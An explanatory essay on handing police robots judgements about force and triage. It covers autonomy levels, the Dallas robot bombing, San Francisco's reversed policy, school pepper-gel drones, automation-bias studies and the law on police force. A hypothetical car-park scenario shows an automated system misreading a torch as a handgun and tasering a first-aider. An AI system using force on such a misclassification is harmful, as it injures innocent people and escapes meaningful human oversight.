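# Delegating use-of-force and triage judgements about people to police robots

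## What judgements about people could a police robot be asked to make?

Police use robots to see into and reach places that are dangerous or awkward for officers. Ground robots on wheels or tracks handle suspected bombs and approach people who have barricaded themselves indoors. Drones fly to emergency calls, survey accident sites and search for missing people. Some large American forces, including New York's and Los Angeles's, also have four-legged robots that resemble dogs. These robots are rarely armed, but *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) reports that police in Dallas killed a gunman in 2016 with explosives attached to a remotely controlled robot, and that forces outside the United States have used robots with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs.

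Much of the work police robots do is by remote control, with a person making the decisions and the machine carrying them out, but software can also make some of the decisions. The two judgements that matter most to the people affected are whether to use force on someone and whom to help first when several people need help at once, which is called triage in medicine. Force here means physical coercion of any degree, from restraint to killing. Delegating such a judgement means leaving it to a machine, so that no human makes it in the individual case.

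In *Policing Police Robots* (2016), the legal scholar Joh predicted that at least some future police robots would be artificially intelligent machines able to use legitimate force against people. Two years later, in *Automated Policing*, Joh imagined armed robots going to tense protests and to encounters with mentally ill people, with "human minders" at a safe distance. The scenario leaves open how much the minders would decide, and most of what follows depends on that.

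### What counts as a police robot

*Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) gives the usual definition of a robot as a machine that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world in turn. Under this "sense-think-act" test, a laptop with a camera is not a robot because it does not act on its surroundings, and neither is a remote-control car with a camera, because its driver does all the processing. Isaacs and colleagues adopt the test for police machines, so a police robot is any machine used in policing that does all three, on the ground or in the air.

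A bomb-disposal robot under remote control meets the definition when the toy car does not because, Calo argues, sensing, processing and acting all come in degrees, and machines under close human control still process a little. NASA's Mars rover, for example, will not necessarily carry out a command that would send it off a cliff, and the pilots of some military drones click on a map and let the aircraft work out its own route. A very simple bomb-disposal robot is a borderline case, and not much depends on whether it counts as a robot.

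The requirement to act matters more, because Calo does not count merely providing information in an intelligible form as acting. Software that scores emergency calls or lists people as dangerous is therefore not a robot, but it can still influence what one does. If a dispatch program has given an address a high risk score, the judgement about the man who lives there may already have been made when a drone arrives.

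### From remote control to delegation

Autonomy is the extent to which a machine performs a given task without human intervention. *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) sets out a scale of autonomy, which Isaacs and colleagues use to sort police machines.

| Level | The human's part | The machine's part | A police machine |
|---|---|---|---|
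| Teleoperation | Makes each decision from a distance | Carries it out | A bomb-disposal robot |
| Assisted teleoperation | Steers and chooses | Corrects or completes a movement | A ground robot that avoids an obstacle its operator has steered it towards |
| Supervisory control | Sets a destination, watches, overrides | Gets there by itself | A drone flying a pre-set patrol route while an operator watches |
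| Executive control | Sets a general goal | Works out the steps and performs them | The Knightscope K5, a wheeled robot, on an unsupervised patrol |

The levels describe tasks, so a single robot can operate at several of them in one shift. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, gives the example of an officer who arrives at a domestic violence call and launches a small drone from the boot of her car. The drone keeps the best distance from her without anyone's input, while a colleague at the station watches the video and controls whatever tools the drone carries. The drone is autonomous in flight but remote-controlled when it uses those tools, so a single label for the whole machine would hide how the tools are controlled, which is what matters to the people in the house.

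Sinclair draws the line by whether the human or the robot acts at the moment of armed force. Diplomats draw a similar line when they speak of autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention. This line is sensible, but using a weapon comes near the end of a chain of judgements, and a machine may have made all the earlier ones.

### The steps of a force decision and of triage

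Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) supplied the standard way to divide such a chain into steps. They distinguish four kinds of function that engineers can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Dividing the use of force against a person in the same way gives eight steps, each of which raises a different question.

1. Detect: is there a person here, and where exactly?
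2. Identify: is this the man in the report, a bystander, or an officer in plain clothes?
3. Judge the threat: what is in his hand, and what is he about to do?
4. Warn: has he heard and understood the order, and how long does he get to obey?
5. Choose the means: talk, wait, use a less-lethal weapon such as a Taser (meant to incapacitate, though it can kill), or shoot?
6. Release: now, with someone standing behind him?
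7. Stop: has he surrendered, fallen, or lost the ability to respond?
8. Give aid: what does he need, and who can bring it?

Machines already perform some of the early steps. Isaacs and colleagues mention security robots that detect a person in a restricted area, Chinese patrol robots that compare faces with a database of suspects, and South Korean designs meant to pick out aggressive behaviour, which is a crude form of step three. None of these tasks involves a weapon. When a bomb-disposal robot carries an explosive charge, by contrast, people make all the judgements and the machine only delivers the weapon. Each step can therefore be given to a machine without the others, but the later steps depend on the earlier ones. If software has labelled a bystander as the reported gunman at step two, an officer can decide carefully at step six and still be judging the wrong man.

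Triage has fewer steps: find the casualties, assess each one, rank them, and assign help. These steps can also be divided between people and machines. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that mental health professionals could watch a drone's live video and decide whether a person in crisis needs an ambulance, an outreach worker, the police or nobody. The drone would do part of the finding, and people would do the rest. A program could also rank casualties after a paramedic has examined them.

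Force and triage judgements belong together because both rank people, by danger or by urgency, with incomplete information and little time. Both are also prone to two kinds of error, either of which can be fatal. In a force decision, a false positive means treating a harmless person as dangerous, and a false negative means leaving a dangerous person free to hurt others. In triage, a false positive means sending the only medic to someone who could have waited, and a false negative means leaving a dying person until last. Any system needs a decision threshold, the estimated probability at which it acts, and moving that threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. At a shooting, the two judgements must be made together, because nobody can safely treat the wounded until someone has decided whether the danger is over.

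### One call, three versions

In one invented case, a car hits two pedestrians in a supermarket car park at dusk and drives off. A woman's leg is bleeding badly, and an older man lies behind a van, struggling to breathe. A passer-by with a torch kneels beside the woman. A caller reports two people lying on the ground and mistakenly says the passer-by has a gun. The police send a drone and a ground robot that carries a Taser and a first-aid kit.

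In the teleoperated version, a drone pilot makes every judgement herself. She flies over the car park, zooms in on the man's hand and sees a beam of light. A similar case occurred in Chula Vista, California, where police began launching drones from the roof of their headquarters in 2018. After a report of a man waving a gun, a drone operator saw that he was holding a lighter and told the officers on their way. Drones are attractive partly because they are fast. By the department's own records, its drones reach the most serious calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 for its ground units. The pilot in the car park example can also wait, because no officer is in danger, and supporters of force-equipped robots count this among their main advantages. However, Isaacs and colleagues raise the worry that an operator will more readily hurt a figure on a screen. She may also miss the older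 man, because she is flying, watching the torch and talking on the radio all at once.

In the supervised version, the drone flies itself and software analyses the video. The software draws a box around the man's hand and labels it "handgun, 84 per cent". It lists the woman as the only casualty, because the van hides the other casualty. It then recommends that the ground robot approach, play a recorded warning, and fire the Taser if the man has not dropped the object within ten seconds. An officer in the control room sees a cropped still of the hand, the label and two buttons. If she presses "approve", the robot disables the only person giving first aid.

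Under full delegation, officers have no buttons to press. A duty officer enters a goal, to make the car park safe and get help to the injured, and the robots do the rest. Suppose the engineers have set the decision threshold for the Taser at 80 per cent. The robot estimates an 84 per cent chance that the man has a gun, so it fires without anyone having looked at the picture. With a threshold of 90 per cent it would have held its fire, but it would also hold its fire in another car park where it gave the same estimate and the gun was real. The human judgement is now made by the people who chose the threshold months earlier and knew nothing about this man.

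Their choice also affects many more people than an officer's would. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, call the prejudice of one official "retail bias" and that of an automated system "wholesale bias". They calculate that a prejudiced caseworker who handles twelve cases a day affects about 3,000 people a year. If software that 300 caseworkers must use has the same prejudice, it affects up to 900,000 people a year, who cannot avoid it by asking for a different caseworker.

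### How much does the approving officer decide?

The supervised version is less safe than it looks, because the officer has the last word but contributes only a yes or no at step six. By then the software has chosen the picture, named the object, left out a casualty, picked the weapon and started a ten-second countdown. She needs a reason to say no, and nothing on the screen provides one. This is why advocates of "meaningful human control" over force ask for more than a button to approve or refuse.

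Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automation, is also a well-documented psychological problem. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, where they follow bad advice. The officer in the car park is exposed to both. She does not look behind the van because no marker is there, and she approves the Taser because the label reads "handgun".

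*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment close to her situation. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, every one marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the first study changed their answer in 58 per cent of cases, and the 423 in the second, online study did so in 67 per cent. Accuracy in the cases where the robot disagreed fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first study and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. This happened even though the robot had told participants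 that it could be wrong and they had committed to an answer before hearing from it, which one might have expected to protect them.

The result deserves somewhat less weight because the images were ambiguous by design, the participants never learned whether they had been right, and most of those who gave way were already unsure. Someone who is guessing is not foolish to defer to a partner if they cannot find out that the partner is guessing too. A control-room officer with good video and years of experience might do better, but they can also face ambiguous images, such as a dark object in a hand at dusk.

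Other studies find a smaller effect, or one that varies with the people and the task. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets a target-identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. Their training may be the reason, but the study could not establish that, and it did not test police officers. In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in its purest form in about 7 per cent of cases, although AI assistance improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make the bias detectably more frequent but seemed to make it more severe, which is a concern for anyone who has only ten seconds to decide.

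Expertise may not be a complete defence either. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people who received no recommendation kept a cautious decision threshold, while recommendations pushed people towards a less cautious one. Experts were better at telling cases apart, but their threshold shifted just as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. A console that required one press to approve a recommendation but a written explanation to reject it would encourage operators to let wrong recommendations stand.

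These problems get worse when people have many decisions to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who watches and steps in, and one "over the loop", who sets goals and reviews results in bulk. Approving each decision is the strongest of these controls in principle, but it becomes rubber-stamping when decisions come quickly. Some scholars whom Isaacs and colleagues cite expect one officer to supervise dozens of robots.

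Telling officers to distrust the machine would not solve the problem, because people also reject good advice. In 1988 the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, overrode it and shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues class this as algorithm aversion, the habit of preferring one's own judgement to a system's even when the system is more reliable. A more accurate system does not necessarily lead people to check it better, either. Earlier research they cite found more automation bias among people working with a consistently accurate system than among those whose system was sometimes poor. An officer whose software has been right about the last two hundred handguns has little reason to check closely when it labels a torch as a handgun.

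## Where have police used armed or force-capable robots, and what happened?

American police first killed a man with a robot in Dallas in 2016, and people still cite that case when they argue about arming police robots. The later American cases are mainly plans that met opposition, plus a commercial system of school drones that has never been used against a real attacker. In the well-documented cases, people chose the target and the force, although not all of them were police officers.

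### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot dead five police officers as a rally against police shootings was ending in central Dallas. He then held out inside a community college. According to CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016), officers fought him for 45 minutes and negotiated for two hours. Police chief David Brown said Johnson laughed at the negotiators and told them he wanted to kill more officers. Brown asked his tactical team for a plan that would not put anyone else in the line of fire, and went to brief the public.

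When Brown came back, the police had a plan, which by his account took them 15 or 20 minutes to improvise. They would attach about a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drive the robot up to a brick wall with Johnson on the other side, and detonate the explosive. Brown approved the plan, and the blast killed Johnson.

The robot was ordinary police equipment that the department had bought in 2008 for $151,000, and officers made every judgement about force. Police identified it as a Remotec F-5 in an early statement, according to 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016), while CNN reported that it was a Remotec Mark V.

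The people involved divided the decision among themselves. Brown decided to use a bomb, but DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* quotes him as saying that his only guidance on its size was not to bring the building down. Two students were hiding in the same building, too frightened to come out until the shooting stopped. An explosives expert told CNN that a pound of C-4 does far more damage to people in an enclosed space than in the open, because of the fragments and the pressure wave. The officers therefore needed to know who else was nearby even more than if they had used a rifle.

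It is hard to judge how well they checked. A grand jury declined to charge the officers in January 2018, about eighteen months after the killing. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that officials had refused press requests for the surveillance video, the autopsies and the transcripts of the negotiations because the investigation was still open. Brown described his part in an autobiography, but said he had deliberately not looked at the investigators' file while writing it. The grand jury's decision does not establish that a bomb was the only way to end the standoff.

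Some evidence also supports the officers' actions. Investigators picked up about 200 shell casings, 118 of them from the 44-foot hallway between the negotiators and Johnson, which helps explain why officers didn't want to walk down it. The distance that protected them might also have given them more time to negotiate, but Johnson claimed to have planted bombs nearby, so waiting was also risky. Brown said, "This wasn't an ethical dilemma, for me."

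### Oakland and San Francisco, 2022

Six years later, a new California law required police forces to list their military-style equipment and get elected officials to approve its use. Forces that had owned robots for years had to write down what the robots were for, and police in Oakland and San Francisco asked for permission to kill with them.

Oakland police wanted to be able to load live rounds into a robot's disrupter in an emergency. A disrupter is a bomb-disposal attachment, a steel tube that normally uses a shotgun shell to fire water at a suspicious package. The police dropped the idea after a public backlash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco supervisors vote to allow police to deploy robots that kill*.

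A draft San Francisco police policy, quoted in part in Blaze Media's *San Francisco police seek approval to use robots to deploy lethal force*, allowed robots as a "deadly force option" when the risk to life outweighed any other option the police had. On 29 November 2022, after more than two hours of debate, the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, approved the policy by 8 votes to 3 and added two conditions. Officers would first have to try other kinds of force and de-escalation, or conclude that these would not work. Only the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could authorise a robot to kill.

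The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) describes using robots to deliver explosive charges that would breach a building or incapacitate or disorient an armed, violent person inside. The department ruled out guns. It had about a dozen working ground robots and had never used one to deliver explosives. All were remote-controlled, so the proposal would not have delegated any decisions to a machine. It was stricter about who decides than the improvised arrangement in Dallas because it specified in advance which ranks would do so.

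Within a week, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors reversed its approval of deadly police robots. More than 50 local organisations had signed a letter against the policy, and several supervisors had joined a protest outside City Hall. CBS News' *San Francisco supes put brakes on deadly police robot policy* calls the 6 December vote unanimous, while EFF, a digital-rights group that had campaigned against the policy, reports it as 8 to 3.

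Both figures are correct because there were several votes. According to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022), the supervisors first voted 6 to 5 to strike out the previous week's conditions, then unanimously rescinded that vote. They then voted 8 to 3 to strike out the conditions and add the sentence "robots will not be used as a deadly force option". All eleven supervisors passed the amended ordinance, including five who had supported deadly robots in November. The board also sent a copy of the robot rules to a committee for more discussion, which left open a later change.

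The ban is still in the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, and in June 2026 the supervisors voted 11 to 0 to let the police keep using the equipment. According to the department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026), officers used small throwable robots seven times in 2025 to locate suspects during searches and other high-risk operations, and nobody was hurt. They used the larger robots only for training.

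The ban covers only deadly force, although the city's public defender had wanted the board to bar police from using robots for any act of force against a person. In their 2022 statement, the police classed an explosive charge of this kind as an intermediate force option, which would move up a category if it caused serious injury or death. An officer could therefore argue that the ban doesn't cover a charge meant only to stun someone. The police seem readier to give up using force with drones. A draft of the San Francisco Police Department's *Department General Order 10.12* (2026) forbids the use of drones as a force option of any kind.

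### Drones against school shooters

In early June 2022, days after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the Taser manufacturer Axon announced plans to develop Taser-armed drones and station them in schools. Nine of the twelve members of its ethics board resigned. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) reports that the board feared the drones would stun innocent students or be hacked, and that Axon halted development.

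Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, has since put a similar idea into practice with Campus Guardian Angel, a drone system that uses pepper gel instead of a Taser. Its chief executive, Justin Marston, says the system was inspired by the Uvalde killings, where police waited more than an hour before entering the classroom, and by the success of small drones in Ukraine. Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 1,800 students, was the first school to install the drones, and the system went into service there in the autumn of 2026.

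The drones sit in boxes near the ceiling until a staff member raises the alarm with an app or a panic button. Pilots in Austin, more than a thousand miles away, then launch the nearest ones and steer them using the school's security cameras and a 3D map of the building. The drones can flash strobe lights, sound sirens, spray pepper gel and, if that fails, ram a person at up to 60 miles an hour. The company aims to launch within 5 seconds of an alert, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60.

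People make the decisions at every stage. According to Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*, one member of the team in the Austin control room finds and follows the person with the gun, another picks the best camera views, and several more talk to teachers and to officers at the school. A tactical commander, who Marston says has at least ten years' experience of hostage rescue, directs the pilots. Bill King, a co-founder, told Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) that people often ask whether artificial intelligence operates the drones and are reassured to hear that it does not.

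The commander roughly scales the force to the threat. If a student with a gun is walking along a corridor, the team can try to persuade him over the drone's radio to put it down. If he is already shooting, they go straight to ramming him or using pepper gel. Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones would not break up a fight but could intervene if one of the students pulled a knife.

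None of these people are police, which is the main novelty of the system. Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* reports Marston as saying that the company will ask local police for permission to use force but will not wait for it in an emergency. In Iowa Public Radio's *3 states are testing out drones* (2026), he also says the drones only come out when a staff member has reported an imminent threat to life. Almost any real launch would therefore be an emergency, and the police would rarely have a chance to refuse. In practice, a company employee in another state would decide whether to use force on someone in a school, and after a mistake the company, the school and the police could disagree over who was responsible.

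The team's target of 15 seconds from alert to contact also leaves very little time to identify the right person. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, worries that a pilot could mistake a fleeing student or an armed officer for the attacker, especially after a false alarm. Kenneth Trump, who runs another security consultancy, doubts that the attacker will be as easy to pick out in a crowded hallway as the plan seems to assume. Marston answers that the commanders' experience lets them tell who the suspect is and when he is about to shoot. That experience is valuable, but hostage-rescue teams usually have more time to identify a suspect.

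Speed depends on the building as well. The drones cannot open doors, and they cannot break windows that have a protective film. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, points out in Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, that several teachers often press their alarm buttons at once, by which time the gunman may be somewhere else. At Deltona the drones do not cover the whole school either. Tampa Bay 28 reports that the company has put 13 boxes of three drones in places such as the auditorium, the cafeteria, the gym and some classrooms. (That makes 39, though an employee gave the total as 40.)

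No school has used the drones in a real attack, so the evidence for them comes from drills. *Photos* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the company had demonstrated them 25 times by March 2026, in exercises with police officers, actors and punching dummies. In one demonstration in October, two drones flew into a room and circled a dummy to simulate distracting an attacker while an officer came in. Drills like these can show that pilots fly fast and hit their targets, but they are much weaker evidence that a team can identify a teenage attacker among hundreds of running students.

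Florida's planned evaluation may not fill the gap. The state will count violent incidents at the schools, measure response times and ask students, parents and staff whether they feel safer. Shootings are so rare at any one school that a handful of schools could go years without one that would test the drones, and a survey of how safe people feel cannot measure how often a pilot would hit the wrong person.

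States have nevertheless been quick to fund the drones. Florida gave $557,000 for pilots at three high schools and has approved another $564,000 for the following school year. Georgia set aside about $550,000 for five schools, and a charter school in Colorado is paying for its own. But in the autumn of 2026, officials in Florida and Georgia told *USA Today* that the drones were not yet operational at five or more of the participating schools, and Deltona is the only one that Police1 clearly describes as live. The district in Broward County, home to another of the Florida schools, said it had not authorised any particular capability, including the pepper spray.

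Schools can influence how the drones are armed. FindLaw mentions discussions about adding Tasers and pellet guns, which a school reportedly refused because the weapons might hit the wrong person. Marston says the company has no plans for lethal weapons. The company does plan versions for workplaces, places of worship and other public venues. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union expects police to adopt such drones too and to overuse them, because remote force is easy and carries little risk for the officer. He says police have overused Tasers in the same way.

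A second American company, Brecourt Solutions, is developing an indoor drone that would fly into a gunman's weapon and release small magnets to jam it. Its founder, Jeff Ross, says the device has jammed pistols, rifles and shotguns in trials and could be on sale by the end of 2027. According to Centrum.cz's *Dron, který dokáže zneškodnit střelce?*, the company's existing drone can begin its launch 0.2 seconds after the system detects an incident, and onboard sensors and computer vision keep it stable in flight. A human operator still does most of the flying, so this is assisted teleoperation. But the launch is automated, and a company that promises to reach a gunman within seconds has an obvious reason to automate more steps.

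### Outside the United States

The best-known armed machine used for crowd control elsewhere belongs to the Israeli army, which polices Palestinians in much of the occupied West Bank. In September 2022 it installed a remotely operated turret above a checkpoint in the city of Hebron. The army said it was testing the turret for dispersing crowds with stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, but no live ammunition. The manufacturer, Smart Shooter, makes aiming software that locks on to a target and follows it as it moves. A soldier chooses whom to fire at, but the machine helps aim. The Hebron turret therefore involves slightly more delegation than the Dallas robot, though it was a much less dangerous weapon.

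Drones that drop tear gas raise a different problem, because no human or machine judges each person affected. The operators choose a place, and the gas affects everyone there, including people trying to leave. Israeli forces used these drones against Palestinian protesters at the Gaza border in 2018, and police in the Indian state of Haryana used them in February 2024 against farmers marching towards Delhi.

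Police in China have used robots mainly for patrols and public display. A spherical robot that appeared alongside officers in Wenzhou in late 2024 was built to carry a net launcher and tear gas. In 2025, humanoid robots walked with officers in Shenzhen, and another directed traffic in Hangzhou. None of these deployments involved the use of force. A robot that combined weapons like those designed for the Wenzhou robot with the face matching some Chinese patrol robots already do would have most of the parts needed to select a person and use force against them without an officer's decision.

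None of these cases is a documented police use of force in which a machine selected the person, although public debate about "killer robots" often assumes that this has already happened. If it had, the records would not necessarily show it. The Dallas case shows that the public may learn little even about a famous killing by remote control. If software labelled a man as armed and an officer pressed "approve", as in the supervised version of the car park case, the police report would probably record the use of force as the officer's decision.

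## Could a machine satisfy the legal rules on police force?

No court appears to have judged a case in which a police machine chose whom to use force on, so lawyers have to reason from the rules for human officers. A machine could follow some of these rules, such as the duty to give a warning, at least as well as a person. Others depend on judging what someone is about to do, which is much harder. The rules also give officers some freedoms because officers can be killed, and there is little reason to extend those freedoms to a machine. Some lawyers argue that human rights law requires a human to decide, however well machines perform.

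### What the law asks of a human officer

The main international standard is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms*, adopted by a UN congress on crime in Havana in 1990. It is not a treaty, but according to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*, many of its key norms are now widely considered binding international law. Officers must, as far as possible, try non-violent means first. When they cannot avoid force, they must keep it in proportion to the offence and their objective, limit injuries, and get medical help to anyone hurt as soon as they can.

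Principle 9 sets stricter rules for firearms. Officers may use them against a person only in self-defence or defence of others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest or stop the escape of someone who presents such a danger. In each case, less extreme means must be insufficient. Officers may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

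Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, permits a killing only if it results from force "no more than absolutely necessary" for one of three purposes: defending someone from unlawful violence, making a lawful arrest or preventing an escape, and lawfully putting down a riot or insurrection. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights applied this test to British soldiers who had shot dead three members of the IRA in Gibraltar, wrongly believing that they were about to set off a bomb. The court accepted that the soldiers had good reason for their belief, but found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated Article 2 because the authorities had planned and controlled the operation badly. The ruling matters for robots because people contribute little besides planning when a machine makes the final decision.

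In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures, and shooting a suspect counts as a seizure. The Supreme Court's *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) bars police from shooting an unarmed, harmless suspect merely to stop him running away. They may shoot if they have probable cause to believe that he poses a threat of serious physical harm to them or to others, if shooting is necessary to prevent his escape, and if they have given a warning where feasible. Under *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the general test is whether the force was "objectively reasonable" from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene. Judges must take into account that officers often decide in a split second.

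In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that judges assessing an officer's use of force must weigh all the relevant circumstances, including earlier events. In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes's car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, two seconds later, fired into the car without being able to see inside, killing Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, in which Felix was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life. The Supreme Court rejected this approach but did not decide whether creating the danger himself counts against an officer.

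The American test is looser than the international one, because force can be reasonable without being a last resort. Asaro (2016) argues in *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* that American law falls short of the UN standards at every level, and that some states had no law on police use of lethal force. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, found a wider problem. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* called for a concerted effort to bring domestic laws on police force into line with international standards. A robot could therefore satisfy a local rule and still violate human rights. Asaro advises designers to follow the international standard except where local law is stricter.

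### Why policing differs from war

Most legal debate about autonomous weapons concerns soldiers, and it does not transfer well to the police. In an armed conflict, soldiers may generally attack enemy fighters because of who they are, even if those fighters are asleep or retreating, and do not have to try to capture them first. Police officers may shoot a person only because of the danger he poses at that moment. Even if he is wanted for three murders, they should arrest him if they can.

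The Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* describes this as a duty to "individuate" force, in contrast to killing people by category. It also points out that the law of war would never be the only law governing autonomous weapons, and often not the main one.

Proportionality also means something different in policing than in war. Military commanders weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and do not count the lives of enemy fighters. Police must take the suspect's life into account, so shooting a shoplifter is disproportionate even if it is the only way to stop him getting away.

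These differences make the machine's task harder. Engineers can program a weapon for use at sea to target a category that sensors can recognise, such as a type of warship. But no uniform, face or object makes a person a lawful target for the police. Even holding a gun is not enough, since the person may be a plain-clothes officer, a shopkeeper defending his till, or someone lawfully carrying a weapon.

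### How a machine would fare with each rule

Imminence is probably the hardest requirement, because software can find a gun in a picture more easily than it can tell what the person holding it intends. Asaro notes that it would have to interpret the knives that Sikhs carry for religious reasons, American suburbanites openly carrying firearms, and toy guns with their orange tips removed. Even people disagree about what looks threatening. At the trial of the Los Angeles officers who beat Rodney King in 1991, defence experts went through the video frame by frame. King was lying face down, and they interpreted a movement of his ankle as a sign that he meant to get up and fight. A designer of threat-recognition software would have to decide whether to train it on the judgements of experts like these or on those of the public.

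Illness and disability make behaviour still harder to interpret. The man in *Graham* was a diabetic having an insulin reaction. Officers thought he was drunk and injured him. Asaro also mentions a deaf man whom police shot after he failed to follow spoken orders.

Context can resolve some of this uncertainty, and a machine might have an advantage here because it could keep the emergency call, the whole video and every order given so far available at once, while a frightened officer may remember only the last few seconds. But a system that classified each short clip separately would repeat the mistake of the lower courts in *Barnes*. It is also unclear what a court would treat a robot as knowing. Courts assess the facts "as then known to the officer", and a robot might have access to thousands of police records that it had not checked or had misread.

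The requirement that force be necessary is stricter for a robot than for an officer, because the robot has more alternatives. It can wait, back away, block a doorway or let someone shoot at it while negotiators talk. An officer who did the same might die. However, a robot may be worse at persuading someone to give up, which is the most important alternative. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that an autonomous weapon is unlikely to be able to defuse a standoff as a human can. That forecast may prove wrong, since software already converses fluently. But a man with a gun also has to believe that he will be safe if he comes out, and he may doubt a promise from the machine that is pointing a weapon at him.

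The duty to warn looks easier for a robot to meet, except that people must have enough time to obey. A robot can identify itself as police and repeat an order loudly in several languages without panicking. It would also have to give warnings more often than officers do, because Principle 10's exception for warnings that would put officers at undue risk doesn't apply when no officer is present. But the countdown in the car park case lasts ten seconds even if the man with the torch is deaf, speaks no English or has his hands pressed on a wound. Human Rights Watch adds that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed machine, and that it may mistake their fear for a threat.

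Proportionality requires comparing things with no common unit, such as a broken arm and a stolen car. Heyns thought robots were good at quantitative problems but limited in the qualitative assessments that decisions about human life often need. However, some parts of proportionality reduce to firm prohibitions. A robot that never fired at a person running away would comply with *Garner*, but it would let some dangerous people escape, including a few whom *Garner* permits police to shoot.

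Police must stop using force once it is no longer justified, which can happen within a second. Officers who have started shooting may fire several rounds before they notice that the suspect has dropped his weapon. A machine could in principle reassess the situation before every shot, but it would have to recognise surrender even when the suspect is thrashing about in pain or cannot raise his hands because a Taser has locked his muscles. If the software mistakes these reactions for resistance, the robot will keep hurting a person who is trying to comply. After using force, the robot must also get the person medical help, which means at least calling an ambulance and letting the crew reach him.

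Human Rights Watch concludes that autonomous weapons would have serious difficulty meeting the requirements of necessity, proportionality and last resort, and that software is unlikely ever to read people as well as people do. The organisation campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, and its claims about the distant future are speculative. Its point about present systems is stronger, because the law leaves so much to judgement. In *Barnes*, the Supreme Court repeated that there is no "on/off switch" for deciding whether force is reasonable, but an armed robot needs something very like one.

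The rules on force mostly limit what police may do, so a robot that never used force would stay within those limits. But police also have a duty to protect the public, and such a robot might fail to stop a man from stabbing someone. The difficult part for a machine is acting when it should, and making its settings more cautious cannot guarantee that it will.

### Does human rights law require a human decision?

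Heyns (2016), in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, concludes that fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that people do not meaningfully control, should have no role in law enforcement. Heyns starts from the officer's duty to protect the public, which soldiers do not have in the same way, and argues that judging force by human rights standards requires more personal involvement than fighting a war does. A fully autonomous weapon removes the person who would be involved, and so endangers the rights to life and bodily integrity. It also endangers the right to dignity, which raises moral questions of its own.

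Heyns did not object to machines that increase what people can do while leaving them in control, but thought those people should meet higher standards, because they have more control over the force than an officer in a struggle. Common Dreams (2014) reports that Heyns, the special rapporteur, questioned at the UN General Assembly that year whether police should be as free as armies to treat remote-controlled weapons as lawful. Heyns also warned that officials might see the label "less lethal" on a weapon and stop checking whether the force was excessive.

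Human Rights Watch quotes two comments by the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. In the 2020 comment, the committee said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons against people at an assembly. In the 2019 comment, which covers all situations, it said that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life.

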